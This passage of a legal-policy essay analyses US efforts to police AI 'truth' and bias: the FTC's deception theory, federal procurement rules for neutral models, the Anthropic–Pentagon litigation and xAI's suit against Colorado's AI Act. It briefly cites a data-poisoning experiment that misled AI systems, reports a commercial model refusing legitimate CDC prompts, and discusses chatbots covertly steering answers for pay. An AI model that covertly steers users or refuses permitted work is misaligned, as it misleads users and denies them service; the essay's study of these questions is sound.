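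FDD is concerned about foreign propaganda, which it thinks the FTC has overlooked. State media in countries such as China and Russia publish large amounts of free text, and models learn from it or cite it. In one experiment that FDD cites, researchers planted false data in a dataset. AI systems then reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation only 6% of the time.

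FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer leans heavily on media that an adversarial government controls. It compares this to the FTC's endorsement guides, under which someone who recommends a product must disclose a hidden connection to the seller. This disclosure would not require an official to rule on whether the information was true. FDD also suggests that a developer that advertises accuracy keep records of its major data sources so it can back up the claim if questioned.

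This approach is attractive because a customer who learns that a chatbot has a political aim can discount its answers on poverty or choose another chatbot, and the government never has to publish the right answer. But FDD's examples fit the FTC's theory only loosely. The FTC targets companies that steer on purpose, whereas a developer may not know how much propaganda its training data contains. The survey figures also show that people rely on chatbots, not that they believe chatbots have no political slant.

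Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised the FTC's former chair Lina Khan, dislikes the draft's politics but finds its core legal claim unremarkable. Under this reading, the theory covers statements about AI models but not statements by them. It could also apply to a company that implied that its chatbot took no money for recommending products, or that the company would use personal information only for the purpose the user had in mind.

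It is unclear whether the FTC would apply the theory evenly. Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, dissented when the agency referred a complaint against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to the Justice Department. He said the complaint's use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but around the same time three states accused Snap of advertising its chatbot as safe for children even though it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents. If the FTC's complaint resembled theirs, it rested on a plain mismatch between marketing and product, and Ferguson's objection to it is hard to reconcile with the new draft.

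### Can the FTC judge the advertisement without judging the answers?

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of TechFreedom, argue that the agency cannot separate the two. They accept that publishers must obey consumer law like any other business, and note that the FTC has often pursued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods. But the FTC's authority covers commercial speech, which in the Supreme Court's phrase does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". An advertisement for a chatbot subscription usually fits that description, but an answer about poverty does not, even if the user pays for it.

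Their best precedent is the FTC's refusal to investigate Fox News in 2004. That July the liberal campaign group MoveOn.org petitioned the agency over the network's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", which was marketing and which the petitioners thought plainly false. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, rejected the petition the day they filed it. He knew of no case in which the agency had investigated a news organisation's slogan, and he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Joe Simons, a later chairman, took a similar position in 2020, when Republican lawmakers wanted the FTC to act against alleged censorship by technology platforms. He said the agency's authority did not extend to "political content curation".

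Both episodes show how the FTC's leaders have understood the agency's powers, though neither binds the FTC or a court. Muris's reason applies at least as strongly to a chatbot that answers questions on every subject.

The FTC has sometimes acted against advertisements for books. *Rodale Press* (1967) concerned *The Health Finder*, which its publisher presented as a health encyclopedia with an answer to any health problem. The commission said it was challenging only the advertising, not the book, and found that the publisher had promised readers in its ads that they could prevent most diseases. A federal appeals court set aside the commission's order in 1968 because the commission had changed its theory during the case without giving the publisher fair notice. In 1971 the FTC adopted a policy of generally not challenging book advertisements that only reported the book's contents or its author's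 opinions.

In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), Agora sold a guide describing a method for reversing type 2 diabetes, and the FTC wanted the court to ask whether reliable scientific evidence supported the method. A federal judge in Maryland declined, because Agora was selling a book and had no commercial interest in the treatments the book described. But the judge found that two statements in the advertising could be deceptive. Agora had said the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it dealt exclusively with diet. It had also said the method was "scientifically proven" to work in 28 days, although it had no evidence of any such test.

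Szóka and colleagues stress that the court could disprove both statements with objective evidence, and that public health was at stake. That is fair, but *Agora* also helps the FTC, because the court could see that the advertisement misdescribed the book without finding out whether the method worked. A claim about how a company trains its chatbot can be equally easy to check. Suppose a company advertises that it never trains its model to favour a party, but gives the people who rate answers written instructions to mark down criticism of the government's poverty policy. Those instructions would prove the advertisement false, whether or not poverty had fallen.

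This view is the FTC's most convincing reply to the charge that it wants to edit chatbots. Arnold & Porter expect the agency to argue that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, including false statements about a product's design. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that principle and cite the agency's earlier AI cases as proper applications of it. Those cases concerned an AI-text detector, a chatbot supposedly able to replace a lawyer, facial recognition, weapons scanners and promises of earnings. Workado, the company behind the text detector, had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

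The three groups object that the new draft reverses the usual remedy. A company that makes a false claim normally has to stop making it. Under the draft, they argue, a company that has made a broad claim must redesign its model to match the FTC's interpretation of that claim or publish a disclaimer that satisfies the agency. They ask readers to imagine an agency ordering a newspaper to change its editorial practices or print a prominent notice of its ideology because the newspaper promises the truth and its readers believe it.

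The comparison works well against a case that rests on a general promise of truth, but less well against one about a specific lie. If a newspaper advertised that "no advertiser sees our stories before publication" while letting advertisers edit them, it could hardly call the false advertisement an editorial judgement.

TechFreedom also objects to the FTC's statement that a company's motive is irrelevant, arguing that an economic motive helps make speech commercial. This objection seems to confuse the motive for advertising a chatbot with the motive for tilting its answers. A company advertises a chatbot to sell it, whatever its reasons for tilting the answers. The objection is stronger if the FTC treats the answers themselves as the deceptive statements.

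### What a promise of accuracy means

Whether hidden steering deceives customers therefore depends largely on what companies have promised. The FTC generally ignores puffery, boasts that ordinary customers do not take literally. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court applied a similar rule under a different advertising law. PragerU, a conservative media organisation, complained that YouTube restricted its videos despite advertising a commitment to free expression. The court held that statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were opinion or puffery.

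TechFreedom puts the AI companies' slogans in the same category. OpenAI says it is "working hard" to make AI more useful and reliable, which describes an ambition. Nobody can measure whether Grok is "truth-seeking". The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised more, advertising accuracy, fairness and freedom from political bias "of any kind", and TechFreedom argues that the FTC could not have enforced even those promises.

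The word "accurate" is harder to dismiss. It would have a definite meaning in an advertisement for a tool that copies figures from invoices, because a tester could count the errors. In an advertisement for a general chatbot, it might mean correct arithmetic, reliable quotations or balanced answers on poverty, and the FTC would have to show which meaning customers took from it.

The draft does little to show this. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that it identifies no deceived consumer and no false advertisement. The draft also cites no survey of what customers believe about bias, although the 1983 policy treats surveys and consumer testimony as good evidence of what an implied claim means. The figure of more than 90% comes from a magazine column about research by Anthropic, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered in their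 conversations with Claude. TechFreedom suggests that the rest may simply have been busy or lazy. The count would also miss anyone who checked the answer outside the conversation.

The marketing quotations may even help the critics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF observe that a company offering a "truth-seeking" or "unfiltered" chatbot promises something different from one offering a "safe, accurate, and secure" chatbot. If companies compete by advertising different priorities, customers have some reason to expect the companies' chatbots to differ.

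Without an express promise, the FTC could argue that people assume a chatbot is neutral unless its maker says otherwise, but its own precedent makes that difficult. *International Harvester* (1984) concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel on farmers who opened the tank. The agency's staff argued that offering a tractor for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The commission refused to call the company's silence deceptive, because such a theory of "pure omissions" would have almost no limit. It instead treated the failure to warn as an unfair practice, which required it to consider the injuries. Moriarty points out that the new draft relies on a similarly broad implied claim and doesn't argue unfairness. Any injury from a hidden slant on poverty would also be less obvious than a burn.

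If a good survey showed that most customers take "accurate" to mean that a company did not tune answers for political ends, the FTC would have evidence of an implied claim. It would still need evidence of what the company had done.

### Hidden payments and hidden equity goals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best savings account, and the chatbot recommends one bank without mentioning that the bank pays the developer for the recommendation. The answer looks like independent advice, so it is likely to mislead a reasonable user. The payment is material because people discount advice from someone who stands to gain. The FTC could prove its case with the contract between the bank and the developer. It would not have to decide which account was best, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that the bank's account was.

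Almost everyone in this dispute would let the FTC act against hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers. Szóka and colleagues say that such advertising may "of course" be deceptive, and note that the agency has long told search engines to separate paid results from ordinary ones. The deception lies in the chatbot's own answer, but that answer is commercial speech because it promotes a product for money. A clear label next to the recommendation would solve the problem.

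Suppose a developer advertises "accurate answers" but trains its model to promote equity between social groups. The FTC names "equity" as an aim for which a company might secretly sacrifice accuracy. The strength of the FTC's case depends on what the training does.

At one extreme, a user asks which ten athletes have won the most Olympic medals, and the model leaves some of them out to make the list more diverse. The official medal table shows that the answer is wrong, and the training instructions show that the developer intended this. The developer would therefore find it hard to defend an advertisement promising accurate answers as puffery.

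But the user may instead ask whether poverty has fallen. The model gives the correct official figure and then, because of its equity training, adds that poverty fell more slowly among minorities. If that is also true, the FTC could hardly call the answer inaccurate. It would have to argue that the addition gave the wrong emphasis, and deciding on the right one is the editorial judgement that Muris declined to make about Fox. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised that it trained for no social goals, since the company's own records could then disprove the advertisement.

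Correcting an AI system for bias can also make it more accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn recommendation system that favoured men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The ACLU also treats hiring decisions as conduct that the state may regulate, and argues that customers expect AI tools to obey discrimination law. If they do, a tool that obeys it does not mislead them. As evidence, the ACLU cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said that AI should treat people fairly, but the survey measured what British adults want from AI, not what American customers think they are getting.

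The choice of "equity" as an example creates a separate constitutional problem. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC is engaging in viewpoint discrimination by treating one side of a political debate as suspect. They add that a future commission could use the same theory against what models say about climate science or vaccines. The FTC could weaken this objection by applying the policy to every hidden political aim and bringing its first cases against companies with different politics. It would still be safer to start with cases about a specific false statement about training than with cases about a general promise of accuracy.

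### Whether the theory overrides state law

The FTC says that the threat of liability under state law is no excuse for a developer that trained its model for equity, and that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the agency has not identified any such law.

Congress can expressly override state law, but it has not done so here. A court can also find that federal law overrides a state law because obeying both is impossible, or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC's own remedy rules out most claims of impossibility. If a prominent notice cures the deception, a company can adjust its model to satisfy the state and tell its customers that it has done so. The company would be unable to obey both laws only if a state required the adjustment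 and also forbade the notice.

The obstacle argument remains. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that state laws push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, and so make hidden distortion more likely. The ACLU replies that courts examine such conflicts for themselves, one state law at a time. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's mere assertion that state law was an obstacle. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, adds that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws but has not done so, and that an agency cannot make up for this with a policy statement.

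Moriarty thinks the draft backs away from the argument Trump ordered the FTC to make, because it says only that state law yields "to the extent" that it conflicts with federal regulation. Ferguson may also doubt the argument, since he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

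## The view that government may set terms for the models it buys

The FTC's theory would cover chatbots sold to anyone. A government that only wants its own chatbots to be accurate and neutral can require that in its contracts, and even firm opponents of truth mandates concede that this is probably allowed. A ministry that buys one history book for its library does not censor the publishers of other history books. But a developer may train one model for all its customers, so a term in a federal contract can change the answers that everyone else gets.

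### What vendors must promise and show

Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

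The order's opening section lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as disfavoured ideas. It also criticises an AI model for changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Anyone can check those pictures against the historical record, but answers about systemic racism are harder to check. If a user asks why poverty is higher among black Americans, and the model includes housing discrimination among the explanations that scholars propose, contracting officers might disagree about whether the answer is a fair summary or dogma.

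*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must include terms on the principles in every new contract for a language model and should add them to existing contracts where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

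A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that breach the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency that wants more can ask about the system prompt, training that affects factual accuracy, the kinds of answers that filters block, and the vendor's own tests for political bias. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any other government's rules, which would include those of Colorado and the European Union.

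None of this requires a vendor to prove that a particular answer is true. Hickok (2026) finds the memorandum too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

The order also directed the budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgements in the system prompt, specifications or test results. On paper, a developer could sell the government a model with a political slant if it disclosed that slant. The order does not let vendors satisfy the truth-seeking principle in the same way.

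The penalties are still serious. Agencies should make the relevant terms material to payment, so that they can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The order also makes the vendor pay for removing its model. A vendor that knowingly lied about a material term to get paid could also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

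### The government as customer and speaker

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the order "likely constitutional" soon after Trump signed it. Reason's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* reproduces the passage, in which he also calls the order's principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded, though he describes the administration in the same sentence as "an irrational regime".

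The simplest argument for this view is that agencies have always written specifications for what they buy. An agency can order boots in a certain size, or a translation service that uses its preferred place names, and a vendor that dislikes the specification can sell to someone else.

The government may also choose its own message. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold federal rules that barred family-planning clinics from counselling patients on abortion within government-funded projects. It reasoned that the government may fund one activity without funding the alternative. The clinics' doctors could still discuss abortion outside the project, as long as the clinic kept that work physically and financially separate.

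Ten years later, in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court explained *Rust* as a case about the government's own message and declined to extend it. Congress had paid for lawyers for the poor but barred them from challenging welfare laws. The Court struck down that restriction because the lawyers spoke for their clients, not for the government.

A chatbot that answers questions on an agency's website is similar to the programme in *Rust*. The agency may require it to give the official poverty figure, just as it could require a leaflet to. When civil servants use a model to summarise reports, the agency is the reader, and its ordinary right to choose a tool is probably enough to justify setting terms. A chatbot that the government bought to help tenants contest evictions from public housing would be more like the legal aid in *Velazquez*. Such a case could arise because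 M-26-04 applies however an agency uses a model, but it would be unusual.

### Speech outside the contract

In 2003 Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. The groups could not spend it on promoting the legalisation of prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several objected to this pledge because they worked with sex workers and because it would limit what they could say at events they paid for themselves.

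The Supreme Court struck down the pledge 6–2 in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. He admitted that the line between them is hard to draw.

Under this rule, an agency may require the model it buys to be free of political slant, but it may not also require the company's chief executive to denounce DEI or the company to remove the slant from the chatbot it sells to the public. Executive Order 14319 mostly respects that limit. It covers only models that agencies buy, and it says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The phrase "developed in accordance with" may exceed the limit, because it concerns how a company trains its model, and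 that model may be the one everyone else uses.

### Why the wording can be looser

A criminal law against "ideological dogmas" would almost certainly be too vague. Courts tolerate more vagueness when the government hands out money, as *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) shows. After a dispute over federally funded exhibitions, Congress told the Endowment, which makes grants to artists, to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs. Karen Finley and three other performance artists sued and lost 8–1.

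Justice O'Connor agreed that the wording was opaque and could raise serious problems in a criminal law or a regulatory scheme. But she wrote that imprecision matters less when government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". An artist who misjudges what decency means may miss out on a grant but does not go to prison. Any programme that rewards artistic excellence also has to use vague criteria.

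*Finley* only partly supports the executive order. The Court relied on the fact that the decency clause merely gave the Endowment something to consider, whereas the order's principles become binding contract terms, and a vendor that breaches them may have to pay for the model's removal. O'Connor also left room for a challenge if the Endowment used its grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints, and a challenger could quote the order's list of disfavoured ideas. The vendor does have some protection, since it can ask what a term means before signing and the order gives it a reasonable period to correct a breach.

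### One model for every customer

If an agency complains that a model's answers on poverty favour one party, the easiest response is to change the system prompt for federal users, without affecting anyone else's answers. M-26-04 lists customisable instructions among the features an agency may ask about. But a new prompt does not reliably correct a slant that the model picked up in training, because the slant may persist in answers that the instructions do not anticipate.

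A developer can also build a separate government model, as Anthropic has done. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

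A large company can therefore maintain separate models, but the expense recurs. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. A small developer might not be able to afford a second line of models.

The remaining option is to retrain the public model. The order does not require this, but a developer may find it cheaper than maintaining two models, much as carmakers sometimes build all their cars to California's emissions standard. Customers with no connection to the government would then get answers shaped by a federal contract.

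*FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) is probably the closest precedent. Congress had banned editorials on public broadcasting stations that accepted certain federal grants. Even a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialise with the rest, because it had no way to separate the two. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 5–4, but indicated that Congress could have required stations that wanted to editorialise to do so through separately funded affiliates.

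A developer that cannot separate its federal model from its public one is much like those stations. If it can separate them at some expense, it is more like the clinics in *Rust*, which had to cover that expense themselves. Much would depend on what the agency required. If a new system prompt would have satisfied the agency, retraining the public model was the developer's own choice. The developer would have a much better claim if the agency demanded changes in training and building a second model was not realistic. No court is known to have ruled on a contract term of this kind.

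### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about what the military could do with Claude, not about whether Claude told the truth. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and on 26 February its CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop them.

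The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon was relying on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute 2–1 on 25 September. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the designation, and she did not address the free-speech question. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the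 full court would probably agree.

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, and neither required the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. They disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Gregory Katsas, whose majority opinion Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, concluded that the cause was the rejected contract term, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of such advocacy and acted only when negotiations broke down. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing criticism, because it had also accepted the restrictions themselves for two years and raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

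Lin also held that the government had exceeded its powers as a customer. Courts give the government more latitude when it ends or refuses a contract, though even then it must justify acting against a contractor for speaking on a public matter. That latitude does not cover a government-wide ban or a boycott by private firms. In her March ruling, which *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling* excerpts, she noted that the ban would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

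Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is compatible with his view of Executive Order 14319, since a government can be free to choose a product without being free to punish the company that makes it.

In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reasoning, officials can exclude a vendor because of how they expect it to train its next model, before any model has misbehaved. This is the most worrying part of the opinion for vendors whose models reflect values that officials dislike. Lin found no evidence to support the Pentagon's fear. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the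 Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it. A civilian agency that expected a vendor's next model to be too "woke" about poverty would also find it harder to claim the deference that judges give to military decisions.

Both free-speech rulings concerned Anthropic's public statements, so they leave open whether training a model is expression. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term is not speech, but a demand for custom-made expression could raise a claim under *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. A term that dictated a model's output about systemic racism would be closer to *303 Creative* than a term about military uses, although a vendor could still avoid such a term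 by not bidding.

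## The dispute over whether an anti-discrimination law dictates what models say

A company can decline a federal contract if it dislikes the terms, but Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have bound every developer of certain AI systems that did business in the state. The law concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it did not list claims that a model had to make or avoid. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would work as a truth mandate by making its chatbot Grok adopt the state's views on race and fairness.

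### What Colorado required

The law applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. These included decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" in the system's intended and contracted uses. They also had to tell business customers how they had tested for discrimination, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated. Each violation could cost $20,000.

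Employers, lenders and others who used a system had their own duties to assess its impact and notify the people it affected (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability or religion. A lender that marks down black applicants because they are black is engaging in differential treatment. A rule has a differential impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, whatever its author intended. The law exempted systems used solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

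### How xAI gets from hiring to orthodoxy

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) starts from the human choices that shape a model's answers. xAI says it makes these choices so that Grok will be "maximally truth-seeking", and cites an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

xAI argues in its complaint that complying with Colorado's law would require it to retrain Grok, change its training data or add filters. One technique it mentions is to balance a training sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" with a copy that uses "she". xAI contends that forcing a developer to make such changes compels speech, because it alters the message the developer chose. It relies on *303 Creative* and on the passage in *Moody* against government efforts to rebalance private speech. It also challenges the required disclosures,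 which it says would make it take a side in a live dispute about what counts as discrimination.

xAI's claim of viewpoint discrimination depends on the law's exemption. The company argues that Colorado banned unequal results the state disliked while allowing those that increased diversity.

The vagueness claim covers much more of the law. Under this claim, the law left unclear how far back "historical discrimination" goes, whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, and when a report of discrimination is "credible". A system was a substantial factor if it generated "any content" that served as a basis for a decision, so even a spreadsheet listing applicants' names and grades might count. The attorney general would both write the detailed rules and enforce them.

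The exemption was probably the law's weakest point, although xAI reads it broadly. Expanding an applicant pool ordinarily means getting more people to apply, not choosing among them. "Participant pool" is vaguer and might cover people a programme has already selected. The legislature could have removed most of this problem by deleting one clause.

On vagueness, "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts apply routinely. "Historical discrimination" is less clear, but the phrase appears in an exemption, so the uncertainty mainly affects companies that want to use that exemption. The spreadsheet example is better evidence that the law was broad than that it was unclear.

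The compelled-speech claim is harder to assess because xAI needs Grok to be free of opinion for one argument and to embody an opinion for another. The complaint describes Grok as guided only by evidence and reason, but to show that building Grok is expression, it says the company's choices reflect a "viewpoint-driven philosophy". A developer can sincerely believe that models should be blunt and empirical, but that doesn't remove the conflict between the two arguments.

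Some of xAI's evidence that rival models have an ideology is also weak. A blogger asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up the car. All but Grok answered "walk", which xAI attributes to "some form of eco-bias". A reasoning error would explain the answer equally well, since the car has to be at the station to be filled.

### The case for treating it as a law about decisions

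Colorado has filed no answer to the complaint, so the best defence of the law comes from civil rights groups and older discrimination law. The ACLU's argument that hiring is conduct, which a state may regulate, is well supported. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, but that this hardly makes the ban a regulation of speech. On this view, an AI score that an employer uses to reject applicants is part of the conduct of rejecting them.

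The law would not have covered most of what people ask a chatbot. When someone asks Grok whether poverty has fallen, no bank or landlord is using the answer to decide on an application. xAI already forbids users of its consumer chatbot from using it to make high-stakes automated decisions about people's jobs, credit or housing. Its terms for business customers do not expressly ban this, and Colorado was mainly concerned with those customers.

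xAI can reply that its consumer and business products run on the same model, so that retraining Grok for recruiters would change it for everyone. That is a fair worry, as it was with federal contracts, but the complaint overstates it. It says that every way of complying requires changes to the training data, the model's internal design or its fine-tuning, then lists new system prompts among the methods that researchers propose. A developer could give such a prompt to recruiters alone, though it might not be enough.

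Companies already face lawsuits over the unequal results of scoring software under laws older than Colorado's. xAI's complaint cites *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screens job applicants, and *Louis v. SafeRent*, about software that scores prospective tenants, to show that algorithmic discrimination is controversial. In one place xAI says existing statutes target intentional discrimination, and in another it says they already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. If the second account is right, it is harder to call Colorado's concern with outcomes a new orthodoxy.

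Reducing bias can also improve accuracy, as in the ACLU's LinkedIn example. Another example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It used predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need, but hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting this would identify sick patients more accurately. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that it would also raise the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

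### A hiring score before and after correction

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for jobs with one employer, and half of each group would do the work well. Software marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable, and it judges 90% of the men correctly. It does worse with women because it deducts points for career breaks, which are more common among the women and don't affect performance in this job. It correctly rejects 90 of the 100 women who would do badly but recognises only 40 of the 100 who would do well, so it judges 65% of the women correctly. Because most applicants are men, it still judges 85% of all applicants correctly, and an employer who checked only that figure might be satisfied.

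The developer then removes the deduction. If few men had taken breaks, their results hardly change, while the software becomes as accurate for women as for men. Overall accuracy rises to 90%, and the share of women marked suitable rises from 25% to 50%, the same as for men. The correction improves both fairness and accuracy because the gap between men and women came from a mistake.

Now suppose the job requires welding, and 60 of the 200 women can weld well, compared with 400 of the 800 men. Software that is right about 90% of each group marks 50% of the men and 34% of the women as suitable. To bring the women up to 50%, the developer would have to mark 32 more women as suitable. The software missed only six women who can weld well, so at least 26 of the 32 would be unable to do the job. Overall accuracy would fall from 90% to at most 88%.

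| | Right about men | Right about women | Right overall | Men marked suitable | Women marked suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points deducted for career breaks | 90% | 65% | 85% | 50% | 25% |
| Deduction removed | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Welding job, before adjustment | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 34% |
| Welding job, equal shares | 90% | 80% at best | 88% at best | 50% | 50% |

Federal employment law already treats the two jobs differently. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer whose test screens out one group more than another has had to show that the test relates to the job. The deduction for career breaks would not meet that standard, but the welding score probably would. Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" impact, so it arguably made the same distinction. A 1991 federal law also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race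 or sex, so equalising the shares in the welding job could itself be illegal.

Real employers seldom know who would have done well, so they often judge accuracy against managers' past ratings. If those managers undervalued women who took breaks, removing the deduction would appear to reduce accuracy.

### The Justice Department joins in

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. Its complaint relies on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Cooper and colleagues report that the department makes two arguments. It says the law compels discrimination, because companies liable for unequal results will adjust their models by race and sex to avoid such results. It also says the law authorises discrimination through its exemption for diversity.

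The first argument has some force for cases like the welding job. A developer that cannot predict which gaps a court will excuse may find it cheapest to eliminate them all. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outscored minority ones and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this fear did not justify a race-based decision, though it decided the case under employment law and left the constitutional question open. The argument is much weaker for the career-break error, because the developer would have to compare results by sex to find the error but could fix it without using anyone's sex.

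The department had a procedural reason to choose equal protection, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases. The choice also spares the department from defending xAI's claim that every choice in developing Grok is protected expression. If a court accepted that claim, AI companies would have a strong argument against the FTC's proposal.

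### The federal government's own standard

President Trump said in his December 2025 executive order that Colorado's law might force models "to produce false results". In March 2026 the White House warned, in a statement that xAI quotes, against letting government use AI to dictate "right and wrong-think". Yet the same administration has set its own accuracy standards in its purchasing rules and in the FTC's July proposal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC named Colorado's law in that proposal even though the state had already repealed it.

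The administration has to answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that it holds companies to their own choices. A company chooses whether to bid for a federal contract and what to advertise. Colorado's duty of care applied whatever the company promised, and a clear notice to customers would satisfy the FTC but probably would not have met that duty.

This difference is real, but it does not fully answer the charge, because the FTC would still decide what a company had promised by calling its model "accurate". In the career-break example, a developer that set out to treat women more fairly would have made its software more accurate. An official who took the fairness goal as a sign of distortion would be wrong. To avoid this mistake, the FTC would have to examine the software's results.

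### An agreed pause and a replacement law

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. The parties agreed to suspend the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April 2026 because nobody opposed it and it would save the cost of litigation. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser may not start an investigation or other enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Cooper and colleagues describe it as protecting xAI. The order's wording does not limit it to xAI, but another company would be taking a risk if it relied on an order in a case it wasn't part of.

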